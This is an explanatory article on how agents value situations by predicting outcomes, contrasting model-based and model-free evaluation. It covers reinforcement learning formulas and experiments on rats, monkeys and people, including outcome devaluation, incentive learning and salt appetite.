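# How agents value situations by predicting their outcomes

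## What it means to value a situation by predicting its outcomes

In model-based evaluation, an agent judges how good a situation is by predicting its likely outcomes and scoring them by what it needs or wants. An agent here is any animal, person or program that chooses actions. This method works even for a new situation, if the agent knows enough about the things in it. For example, someone who has never seen a rope bridge with half its planks missing can still tell that crossing it is a bad idea. The main alternative is model-free evaluation, in which the agent keeps a running score of how well similar situations have gone before and uses that score instead of predicting specific outcomes. Psychologists and neuroscientists study both methods in animals and people, and engineers build both into programs. These fields take most of their shared terms from reinforcement learning, the branch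 of computer science that deals with agents learning from reward.

### A pond with crocodile tracks

An antelope arrives at an unfamiliar pond and finds fresh crocodile tracks in the mud. It can drink or walk away. To choose by predicting the outcome of each option, it has to do four things.

It has to represent the situation, which includes the water, the tracks and the condition of its own body. It then has to predict what follows from drinking and from walking away. For that it needs an internal model (many authors write "world model"), which is whatever the agent has learned, or has had from the start, about which states follow from which states and actions. A state is how things stand at one moment, as far as they matter to the choice. An outcome is a state that the agent predicts will follow, such as a quiet drink or a crocodile bite. Suppose the antelope's internal model gives the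 bite a chance of 2% and the quiet drink 98%. Next it has to score these outcomes. Let the drink be worth 1, the attack −100 and walking away 0. Finally it has to combine the scores into one number for each action, by multiplying each score by its probability and adding up. Drinking comes to

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = 0.98 − 2 = −1.02

which is less than 0, so the antelope does better to leave.

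Now let a badly dehydrated antelope come to the same pond. Water is worth 5 to it, and the sum becomes

0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−100) = 4.9 − 2 = 2.9

so it should drink. The prediction has not changed; the need has. With these invented numbers the balance tips once water is worth a little over 2. One can also ask how much danger the animal should put up with. When water is worth 1, drinking pays only if the chance of an attack is below about 1%. When water is worth 5, the limit rises to nearly 5%.

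Prediction and scoring draw on different knowledge, and *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (Solway and Botvinick, 2012) treats them as separate functions. A transition function gives the probability of arriving in each state after a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An agent that stores them separately can revise one without changing the other. For example, news about crocodiles changes the 2% probability, while a hot afternoon changes the reward of 5. The parts can also go wrong separately. An antelope that mistakes crocodile tracks for a tortoise's has misrepresented the situation, even if it knows what crocodiles do. An antelope that correctly predicts the chance of a bite but underrates how bad a bite would be has made a scoring error.

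The scores ultimately come from basic values, which are sources of reward that the agent does not derive from another goal. For an animal, one basic value is relief of thirst. For a game-playing program, it may be a score of 1 for a win, written in by a programmer. A path to the pond, by contrast, is good only because it leads to water. For bodily needs, the size of the reward depends on a drive, a measure of how far the body is from the state it needs. In the example, the drive raises water's score from 1 to 5. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) likewise describe a form of reinforcement learning in which a state's value depends on the subject's motivation, so water is worth more to a thirsty subject.

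### Reward, value and the Bellman equation

The pond is an easy case because all the consequences arrive at once. Usually an action's good and bad consequences arrive over many steps, so the score of a single outcome is a poor guide. Reward is the immediate score of one outcome, while value is the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onward. A dry path that leads to a spring brings no reward while the animal is walking, but it can have a high value.

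Later reward usually counts for less. For each step of delay, the agent multiplies the reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 5 counts as 5 on the next step, 4.5 on the step after that, and 4.05 one step later. If γ is 0, the agent counts only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

Value also depends on what the agent will do later, and so on its policy, the rule that sets which action it takes in each state (or with what probability). In a five-by-five grid, for example, suppose that bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, while any move out of one special square gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge. With γ at 0.9, the special square has a value of only 8.8 for an agent that moves at random, because it will probably soon bump into the edge. The same square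 has a value of 24.4 for an agent that always picks the best move, because it can walk straight back and collect the 10 repeatedly.

The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these quantities together for an agent that acts as well as possible:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of the present state s, a is an action, and s′ is a possible next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after doing a in s, which the internal model supplies. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, and γV(s′) is the value of the next state, discounted once because it is one step away. Σ is the sum over all possible next states, each weighted by its probability, and "max" selects the highest sum among the available actions. The value of a state is therefore the highest sum of expected reward and expected discounted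 value of the next state that any available action gives.

The pond example is a special case of the equation. If it ends with the drink, the bite or the departure, V(s′) is 0 for every outcome, so only the rewards contribute to the value.

Walking away need not be the end of the story, though. Let the dehydrated antelope know of a safe spring, where it would get its drink on the third step from now. At the edge of the spring the value is 5. One step back it is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and two steps back, at the pond, it is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. That beats the 2.9 for drinking among the tracks, so the antelope should walk. If the drink at the spring comes on the sixth step the walk is worth 2.95 and still wins, barely. On the seventh it is worth 2.66, and the antelope should take its chance with the crocodile. (This leaves out that thirst gets worse on the way.)

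The calculation worked backward one step at a time, and each step used only the value next to it. The equation is useful largely because V appears on both sides. An agent that already has the right values for the neighbouring states can look one step ahead, choose the action with the best sum, and do as well as if it had traced the whole future.

### Predicting or remembering

A model-free agent gets its values another way. It keeps a number for each state, or for each action in each state, and after every step it moves that number a little toward what has just happened:

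new V(s) = V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and α (alpha) is a small step size, such as 0.1. The bracket holds the prediction error, which is the difference between what the step brought (its reward plus the stored value of the state it led to) and the value the agent had previously stored. The agent predicts only an amount of reward, not whether that reward will be water, shade or company. Dolan and Dayan describe the method as replacing computation with memory.

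Looking up a stored value takes very little computation at the moment of choice, but the agent needs repeated experience to update that value. For example, an antelope that has drunk at a pond many times while mildly thirsty might have stored a value of 1 for doing so. One drink while dehydrated, worth 5, raises the stored value to 1.4. After ten such drinks, all of them safe, it is about 3.6. A model-based antelope would value the drink at 5 immediately, because it scores the predicted drink by its present thirst.

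The difference is greater when the danger is rare. If crocodiles attack on 2% of visits, more than a third of model-free antelopes would make fifty visits without being attacked and would have learned nothing bad about the pond. The others would learn of the danger only by being attacked, if they survived. An antelope with an internal model can predict the danger before it is ever attacked, for instance because it has seen what happened to another antelope.

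Prediction gives the same flexibility on a longer route. Solway and Botvinick discuss a thought experiment by Niv, Joel and Dayan in which a rat makes two left-or-right turns in a maze to reach one of four places, each containing something different. When hungry, the rat turns left twice and gets cheese. Thirst changes the value of the four endings, and a rat that evaluates by prediction then makes a different first turn, even though it has never run the maze thirsty. A rat that relies on stored values for each turn would have to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before changing its first turn.

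Model-based evaluation has its own drawbacks. The agent has to acquire an internal model, and a bad model will produce bad values. The calculation also takes time and memory at every choice. A simple running score may well work better where the world is hard to predict but easy to sample.

The two methods are also hard to tell apart by watching an agent's behaviour. An antelope that stored one number for "this pond when thirsty" and another for "this pond when not thirsty" would change its behaviour with its thirst without predicting anything. A change of need therefore distinguishes the methods only when the agent has had no chance to learn under the new need. The revaluation test is based on this idea. Experimenters change what an outcome is worth and watch what the animal does before it can relearn. Agents can also mix the two methods, as people do.

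### Where the looking ahead stops

An agent with four possible actions at each step must consider 4¹⁰ sequences, a little over a million, to look ten steps ahead, and chance adds more possibilities. Dolan and Dayan describe the search as a tree, with the present state at the root and possible futures as branches, and note that deeper trees soon require unrealistic amounts of processing and working memory. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, too many for any player to work through.

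So the agent has to stop early and put something in place of the part it has not looked at. After n steps it takes a stored estimate of the value of the state it has reached in imagination, here written V̂(sₙ), and adds it to the rewards along the way:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV̂(sₙ)

If the internal model is right, looking n steps ahead multiplies the effect of a mistake in the stored estimate on the present choice by γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, ten steps cut that effect to about a third, and twenty steps to about an eighth. Deeper search therefore usually gives better choices but takes longer. Gerald Tesauro found this trade-off in the 1990s with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned its stored estimates by playing against itself and then looked a few moves ahead from each position. A strong chess player similarly follows a few lines of play and then judges by feel whether the resulting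 positions are good.

A working model-based agent is thus partly model-free, or at least relies on stored values where its foresight ends. Daw and Dayan (2014), in *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation*, start from the severe computational demands of model-based reasoning and study how a brain might carry out the calculations and include model-free values in them. The evidence at the time amounted mostly to hints, and they call the article "more preview than review". The pond example also relied on a stored value. A drink is worth 5 to a dehydrated animal partly because of the days of life it makes possible, and the antelope uses the 5 instead of imagining those days one by one.

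An agent can also save effort by sampling. A rollout is one imagined sequence of states that the internal model produces, and the average over many rollouts approximates the full sum. But a small sample can miss rare events. If the mildly thirsty antelope imagines twenty visits to the pond, there is a two-in-three chance that no crocodile appears in any of them. In that case the antelope values the pond at +1 instead of the correct −1.02, and drinks. Even with a hundred rollouts, the chance of missing the crocodile is 13%.

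Solway and Botvinick propose that the brain assumes that reward has occurred and uses Bayes' rule to infer which course of action would best explain it. This is still model-based evaluation, because the inference uses the same knowledge of what leads to what and how much each outcome is worth.

### Planning at the moment of choice and planning in advance

So far, the antelope has done all its calculations while standing at the water's edge. Planning at the moment of choice has the advantage that all the effort goes into the current situation, including the tracks there and the antelope's thirst. However, it is slow, and the agent often discards the results afterwards.

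An agent can also plan in advance. While resting in the shade, the antelope might imagine coming to the pond dehydrated, work out the 2.9 and store it. In reinforcement learning, the standard technique of this kind is Dyna. The program acts in the world and learns an internal model from what happens. Between actions, it picks a state and an action it has tried before, uses the internal model to predict the result, and applies the model-free update rule as if the result had been real. The stored values improve with no further experience, and the program only has to look them up when it needs them. But they can become outdated. If a second crocodile has moved in since the antelope worked out the 2.9, the antelope can't tell from the stored value that the danger has changed.

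Planning in advance makes it harder to tell whether an agent uses prediction. A fast choice from a stored value looks the same whether the value came from real visits or imagined ones. An observer who sees no sign of deliberation can conclude that the agent is not predicting now, but can't rule out that it predicted earlier.

### Craik, Hull and Tolman

The idea of choosing actions by predicting their outcomes is older than its mathematics. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works by modelling. He broke prediction into three steps: translate outside events into symbols, derive further symbols from these, and translate the result back into events. Machines of his day already did this, such as Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations in the way the sea does. An organism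 that carried in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. Craik saw that this would help it survive, since even an animal that can represent danger before it comes gains "avoidance instead of repeated bitter experience". His three steps cover prediction, but not what makes one alternative better than another.

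Psychologists who worked with rats had by then been arguing for some time about whether animals predict at all. Clark Hull and his allies held that an animal's surroundings and inner state trigger a response directly, through connections that past reward has strengthened. This process was often compared to a telephone switchboard. Edward Tolman held that rats learn a "cognitive map" of their surroundings and use it to find their way to what they want.

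Solway and Botvinick describe two maze experiments that supported Tolman's view. In one, from 1929, rats ran a maze for several sessions without finding food at the exit. When the experimenter then put food there, the rats entered far fewer blind alleys as soon as they had discovered it, so they must have learned the layout before there was any reward for doing so. In the other, from 1930, rats could take three paths to the end of a maze. They tended to switch to the second-shortest path when a barrier stood at one point on the shortest, but took the third and longest when the barrier stood at a different point.

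Stored responses alone don't easily explain either result. But the results are weaker evidence for prediction in general, because mazes are an unusual kind of task. Dolan and Dayan point out that rats may have specialized mechanisms for geometry, or may approach places they associate with food regardless of what their actions bring about. Later experimenters therefore used levers instead of mazes.

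## Rats whose food has lost its worth

A rat that presses a lever for food pellets may have learned that pressing brings food, or it may only have learned to press. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested which was true by making the food unappealing to the rats. If a rat presses because it expects that food, it should then press less.

### How the revaluation test works

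The experimenters taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. They also gave the rats a second kind, regardless of what the rats did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

Next the experimenters gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. They let the rats eat it away from the lever and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several such pairings the rats ate less of it. The experimental group was given an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever, and the control group to the free food. Finally all the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing. In both experiments the experimental group pressed it less than the control group did.

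The control group rules out some simpler explanations, such as illness making the rats sluggish or turning them against the whole chamber. Both groups had been ill, and both had developed an aversion to one food. In later tests that again used food as the reward, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

It also matters that no food came during the test. If the spoiled pellets had kept coming, a model-free rat might have started with a stored value of 1 for pressing, then received a pellet now worth −1 each time it pressed. With a step size of 0.1, the stored value would fall to 0.8 after one press and below zero after seven, so this rat would soon stop pressing too, without having predicted anything. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, saw this kind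 of relearning when rats worked for spoiled sugar water. The rats began at about the same rate as the controls, then quickly slowed down as the sugar water arrived. When nothing arrives, every rat learns the same thing from each press, so both groups slow down, and a difference between them has to come from what they already knew.

The experimental rats had never pressed the lever and got a food they disliked. To press less than the controls, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad. A purely model-free rat can't do that. The experimental rats may have combined the two at the lever or earlier, while lying ill in their cages. The test also doesn't rule out a simpler process. The sight of the lever may excite a rat because the rat associates it with food, and making the rat dislike the food could remove that excitement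 even if the rat didn't know what pressing does.

### After long training

Rats press less for a food that has been spoiled, but Adams reported in 1982 that this effect disappears with enough practice. According to the summary in *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014), rats trained for about 250 rewarded presses press less once the food is spoiled, while rats trained for about 500 press as much as rats whose food is still good.

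The usual explanation is that pressing has become a habit, a response that the surroundings trigger directly, much as Hull thought all learned behaviour worked. In reinforcement learning terms, model-free evaluation has taken over from model-based evaluation. A rat in these experiments presses, goes to the food tray, returns and presses again, always in the same order. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest instead that, with practice, the rat may fuse these movements into one unit and choose the unit as a whole. It then reaches the food in the middle of the sequence, where it no longer checks what the food is worth.

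They reasoned that such a rat should start checking again if pressing went unrewarded for long enough, because deliberating does little harm when there is no reward to delay. To test this, they gave 20 rats about 450 deliveries of sugar water each. Then, on three days, half the rats received lithium chloride after drinking the sugar water, and the other half received harmless saline. In a ten-minute test without sugar water, the two groups pressed about equally for the first five minutes. In the last five, the rats with the aversion pressed significantly less. After the long training, they still knew what the lever brought and had only stopped using that knowledge.

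The recovery fits the idea of fused actions but doesn't prove it. Dezfouli and colleagues accept that the absence of sugar water may have made the chamber seem like a new situation, which could have brought deliberation back. Rats trained with two levers stay sensitive to the food's worth even after long training, but this finding fits both explanations. The next movement varies when there are two levers, so the actions should not fuse. A rat that has to keep track of which lever is better also has a reason to keep predicting.

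### Trying to produce habits in people

If practice alone turns an action into a habit, overtraining should easily produce habits in people. But de Wit, Kindt and colleagues found only one earlier demonstration of this, as they report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). In that study, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for snacks. After eating their fill of one snack, the people trained for three days changed their key pressing less than those trained for one. De Wit and colleagues made five attempts of their own to produce habits through overtraining.

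In two of these, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to one wrist or a loud noise in one ear. The experimenters then disconnected an electrode or removed an earpiece, making one of the two responses unnecessary. In a third, people earned coins until a "stock market crash" made some of the coins subtract points. The last two attempts repeated the snack experiment, in New York and Amsterdam. The table gives the amount of training and a Bayes factor, which compares how well the results fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor above 1 favours the hypothesis that longer training made no difference to how well people adjusted.

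| Task | People | Short training | Long training | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Preventing a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48, or 96 over two days | 0.71 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 over three days | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average | 3.96 |
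| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average | 3.71 |

People adjusted well in all five experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, they responded 74% less on the disconnected side and only 2% less on the other. In New York, pressing for the unwanted snack fell by 0.24 presses a second after one day of training and by 0.40 after three, so longer training did not make people more rigid. The noise experiment gave slight evidence that it does, but people who trained over two days in that experiment adjusted at least as well as those who had one long session.

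These results don't show that people lack habits. Participants in every experiment still made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which everyday habits took 66 days on average to form. Healthy adults may also override a habit when they know someone is testing them, especially if the instructions remind them each day that they can stop pressing for a snack they don't want. Tricomi's participants heard that instruction only on the first day, and they worked inside a noisy brain scanner.

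*Kicking the habit* (2018) gives another reason for caution in calling a response habitual. It reports that alternative tests of seemingly habitual behaviour in people consistently found that their knowledge of outcomes could have controlled it. Someone who keeps working for a spoiled reward may still be predicting, but with a poor grasp of which reward is coming or what it is now worth.

### Thirsty rats that don't work for a drink

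The antelope at the pond valued water at 5 as soon as it was dehydrated. Rats don't always adjust their values this quickly. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. A rat that valued predicted outcomes by its current need should have switched to the action that earned sugar water. The rats did so only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

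An animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given state of need by consuming it in that state, which Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call *incentive learning*. This also applies when a need weakens. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then gave them more to eat. In a test without pellets, being less hungry had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten pellets in that better-fed state. Burton and Balleine list similar results for drugs, sex and warmth.

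Even the most basic needs seem to require some of this experience. Burton and Balleine cite work on rat pups that did not look for food when deprived of it unless they had eaten in that condition before, and similar evidence for water and thirst. (Rats that suddenly need salt are a striking exception, which the forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* sets against these results.)

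None of this means that the thirsty rats failed to predict. They could have known perfectly well which action led to sugar water and still have scored the drink at its old worth. Suppose the rat stores a score U for each outcome in each state of need, and revises it whenever it consumes that outcome in that state:

new U(outcome, need) = U(outcome, need) + α [ h − U(outcome, need) ]

Here h is the strength of the body's reaction to the food or drink. The equation and the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to score pellets and sugar water at 3 each, and keeps both scores when it first becomes thirsty. It then has no reason to prefer either action. But when it drinks sugar water while thirsty, its body reacts with an h of 5. If α is 0.1, thirty sips raise the sugar water's score from 3 to about 4.9. The rat now prefers the action that brings sugar water, even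 though it has learned nothing new about the lever or the chain.

The rule is much like the model-free update, but it stores the worth of an outcome instead of the worth of an action. The rat still needs an internal model to know which action brings the outcome. It predicts the outcome anew each time, then recalls that outcome's worth from memory. It can therefore respond sensibly to a familiar need, even when the way of meeting it is new. But if the rat has never eaten or drunk while feeling a particular need, the worth it remembers will be outdated.

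### Having to taste the spoiled food again

If a rat has to learn the worth of a drink by drinking it, one bout of illness should not be enough to make it stop working for that drink. Balleine and Dickinson tested this in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay. Sugar water might become a signal of coming illness, in which case the rats should press less right away. Alternatively, the illness might leave a link between sugar and nausea that the rats would discover only when they next tasted the sugar.

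The results supported the hidden link. In a test where no sugar water was given, only rats that had tasted it again after the illness pressed the lever less. The original rats of 1981 had also had a chance to taste their food again after being ill, because they were given it at each further pairing with illness.

Robert Rescorla then found rats that didn't need to taste the food again before changing their behavior. In experiments he published in 1992 and 1994, hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and he paired one of the foods with illness just once. The rats then cut back on the action that had earned that food.

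Balleine and colleagues found a likely reason in the apparatus. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the drink. After a single illness, rats that had not tasted the drink again pushed the panel less but kept pressing the lever. Rescorla's chambers had no such panel, so pressing or pulling was a rat's last action before getting the food. Perhaps illness immediately reduces the last action before a reward, but reduces earlier actions only after the rat tastes the reward again.

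To test this, they trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, with the lever first for half of them and the chain first for the others. Right after a session with sugar water as the reward, eight rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness. Another eight received it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar water. The two groups had worked at similar rates in that session, between 5.5 and 6.9 responses a minute for each action. The next day, in a test without sugar water, the rats that had received the drug right after the session performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first just as often.

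In a second experiment, all 16 rats received the injection immediately. The next day, with the lever and chain removed, half got thirty small servings of sugar water and the rest got plain water. When the lever and chain were put back, the rats re-exposed to sugar water performed the earlier action less than those given plain water. Both groups performed the last action equally rarely.

Balleine and colleagues favour an explanation with two processes. The lever or chain that a rat touches just before the reward may excite the rat by its association with the sugar, and illness weakens this excitement directly. The earlier action depends on what the rat has learned the sugar is worth. They also consider a single process, in which the rat links the last action to the sugar's most obvious features, such as its taste, and the earlier action to vaguer ones, which become unpleasant only when the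 rat meets them all together again.

On either explanation, the earlier action gives better evidence of prediction than the last one. The rats tasted the sugar with nothing to press or pull, and then performed the earlier action less, even though it had never led directly to the sugar. A weaker attraction to whatever is next to the food would not easily produce that result. But it can reduce the last action on its own, so some of the drop in a simple revaluation test may have little to do with predicting an action's outcome.

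### Pleasure, disgust and the value of a goal

Dickinson and Balleine's *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994) argues that hunger and thirst do not directly influence the value of a goal. In its account, knowledge of what an action brings is separate from the process behind the body's reactions to food and drink, which responds automatically to need. Need can affect the value of a goal only if the animal notices its own reaction to the food and learns from it, so a rat has to taste something to find out that it wants it.

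Dickinson and Balleine went on to identify this reaction with conscious feeling. On their view, a thirsty rat that drinks sugar water feels pleasure, while one that has been ill feels disgust, and the rat learns from this feeling what the drink is now worth as a goal. The function of consciousness would then be to connect bodily needs with plans. The lecture notes *An Interface Problem* similarly describe awareness of states such as hunger and revulsion as letting preferences follow bodily needs, but only loosely. This looseness may be useful. Dickinson and Balleine write that it leaves goal-directed actions "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation", so an animal can pursue something that its body does not need at the moment.

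The proposal explains why animals must consume the outcome, and why this holds for needs as different as food and warmth. It also fits ordinary experience, since people often discover that they no longer like a food only when they take a bite. Burton and Balleine still hold a version of it, in which emotional feedback from eating or drinking gives a goal its value.

The experiments support a weaker claim. They show that, for some actions, a change of need affects behaviour only after the animal has consumed the outcome while in the new state. Consuming it must therefore produce some signal that changes the stored score, but the experiments don't show that the rat feels this signal. In the equation above, h could be neural activity that the rat is never aware of, and the rat would behave the same way. A program could use the same rule with a sensor reading as h.

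*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (2016) describes a more detailed mechanism, using a computer model of the brain regions that rats need for the revaluation test. Its central hypothesis is that two of these regions, the basolateral amygdala and the insular cortex, reactivate representations of outcomes such as foods, and that these representations then bias which action the rat chooses. This mechanism would work whether or not the rat felt anything.

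A defender of the feeling account can reply that the signal has to reach the part of the mind that makes plans, and that this is all it means for the signal to be conscious. The lever experiments can't test this theory of consciousness. To decide between the accounts, an experimenter would have to change the feeling without changing the signal, and there is no agreed way to measure a rat's feelings independently of its behaviour and brain activity.

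### The amygdala and its connections

Studies of brain damage give separate evidence that predicting an outcome and scoring it are different processes. Many of them concern the amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the brain, and especially its basolateral part. According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, rats with damage there adjust their behavior less when a food loses its worth, even if the food arrives during the test. If they were only unable to recall the food, its arrival should have helped, so the damage seems to affect the scoring. The damage also stops a food cue from boosting the action that earns that food, though the cue still makes the rat more active in general. This suggests that the basolateral amygdala attaches value to the sensory details of a specific outcome.

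The results in monkeys are similar. *The drive to strive* describes experiments in which monkeys choose between objects that cover different foods. After eating their fill of one food, healthy monkeys mostly pick the objects that cover the other. Monkeys with amygdala damage make this switch much less often, and the problem is long-lasting. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, has a similar effect.

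Burton and Balleine place the value of goals in a network that joins the basolateral amygdala to the insular, orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex, and knowledge of which action brings which outcome in a second network centred on the striatum. This division resembles Solway and Botvinick's separation of the reward function from the transition function. Balleine and colleagues also cite a 2001 lesion experiment on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, as evidence for the two processes they propose for the last action and the earlier one. Damage to its core removed rats' sensitivity to an outcome's worth but left the exciting effect of food cues intact, while damage to its shell removed the cues' effect but left the sensitivity intact.

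Newer work examines how particular brain regions and connections contribute. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) extends incentive learning to mice. The mice tasted sugar water in a new state of hunger before a test without reward. The paper attributes the updating of the sugar water's value to the orbitofrontal cortex.

In *Inactivation of the Basolateral Amygdala to Insular Cortex Pathway Makes Sign-Tracking Sensitive*, Keefer, Kochli and Calu (2022) studied rats that are drawn to a cue for food and normally keep responding to it after the food has lost its worth. When the experimenters silenced the connection from the basolateral amygdala to the insular cortex, these rats began to take the food's worth into account. This connection therefore appears to keep some animals attracted to a cue after its food has lost its worth, although the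 amygdala can also make behaviour more flexible.

Learning also changes the amygdala's neurons. In *Instrumental learning enhances the intrinsic excitability of basal amygdala projection neurons*, Wise, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues (2026) trained rats with rewards or punishments, then recorded from neurons in slices of their brains. Both kinds of training made the neurons easier to excite, and in the punishment task the rats with more excitable neurons had performed better. The region therefore seems to take part in learning about bad outcomes as well as good ones, although recordings from slices can't show what these neurons contribute while a rat is making a choice.

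## Rats that suddenly need salt

Rats that have never drunk sugar water while thirsty don't work harder for it when they become thirsty. A new need for salt, however, can change behaviour at once. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats to avoid a lever that signalled disgustingly salty water. They then made the rats hungry for salt for the first time and observed how they responded when the lever next appeared.

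### From disgust to attraction

The solution was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats won't normally drink anything that strong, so the experimenters squirted it into the mouths of 12 rats through an implanted tube. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came out before each squirt of sugar water. A third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

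After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium loss. The next day the levers came out again, without any squirts. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went up to it and within seconds were sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the salt lever's spot before the lever came out.

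The rats responded to the sugar lever much as before and still ignored the third one. The third lever is the more useful control, because the rats were already so keen on the sugar lever that they could hardly become keener. If salt hunger had simply made them restless, they should have shown more interest in the third lever too. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats find a metal lever attractive, but that doesn't explain why salt hunger changed only their response to the salt lever.

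The rats did not taste the salt again until then. When they did, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes pleasant, 40 times as much as on any earlier day. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever. This reversal is weaker evidence of prediction than the first reappearance, because by then the rats had tasted strong salt in both states and could have stored a separate value for each.

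In 21 other rats, the experimenters counted neurons containing Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. Salt-hungry rats that saw the lever had more of these neurons than normal rats in regions involved in reward, with increases of about 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens and more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons. Salt hunger without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The percentages are rough because the 21 rats were divided among four conditions. Even an increase of more than 333% in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

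*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that used tones instead of levers. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, at first fired strongly only for the tone that signaled sugar. Once the rats were short of sodium, the same neurons fired at least as strongly for the tone that signaled salt, before the rats had tasted salt again. Rats can't approach and nibble a tone as they can a lever, so the firing was probably not just a result of approaching the cue.

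### Why one stored value is not enough

A model-free rat with a single stored value for the salt lever would have kept avoiding it. If each squirt is worth −1 and the step size is 0.1, the lever's stored value is about −0.995 after 50 pairings. The injections don't change this value, because the rule updates it only when the lever appears. Showing the lever without a squirt moves the value towards 0, but never above it. If salt is now worth +1, the model-free rat needs seven more squirts before the lever's value becomes positive, whereas the real rats stopped avoiding the lever without any more squirts.

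The result makes sense if the rat predicts which outcome is coming and scores it by its present need:

V(lever, need) = Σ P(outcome | lever) × U(outcome, need)

U is the worth of an outcome in a given state of need, as in the equation for incentive learning. The salt lever always brings salt, so P is 1. If U(salt) changes from −1 to +1 when the body runs short of sodium, the value of the salt lever also changes from −1 to +1. The value of the sugar lever doesn't change, because U(sugar water) stays the same.

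Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, likewise conclude that the rats predicted the saltiness of the squirt separately from how unpleasant it had been. They point out that predicting saltiness is not enough, because all the rats' memories of intense salt were bad. The rats also need some indication that salt is good now.

That part is probably innate. A shortage of salt can kill, so an animal that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die first. But it is hard to be sure that a need is completely new to a rat. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* raises the possibility that the rats had occasionally been slightly short of salt, eaten slightly salty feed, and learned that salt is good at such times. Similarly, thirsty rats work harder for very dilute sugar water even if they have never drunk it while thirsty, perhaps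 because it tastes like the plain water they have drunk all their lives.

Even if the rats had learned the value of salt in this way, they had never seen the lever while short of salt, so they would still have had to combine what the lever signalled with salt's new value. The doubt is therefore about where the score came from, and doesn't weaken the case for prediction.

### Cues and actions

Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which salt-hungry rats did not choose actions that had earned salt until they had tasted salt while hungry for it. This suggests that salt is not simply an exception to incentive learning. The kind of task also seems to matter.

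Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain accounts for bodily need differently when it evaluates cues than when it evaluates actions. In cue-driven (Pavlovian) learning, a cue is followed by an outcome whatever the animal does, as the salt lever was. In action-driven (instrumental) learning, the animal must act to get the outcome. On this account, an action's value depends on the remembered worth of its outcome, while a cue's value depends on which outcome it predicts and the body's current state. Burton and Balleine draw the same contrast between actions and responses to cues.

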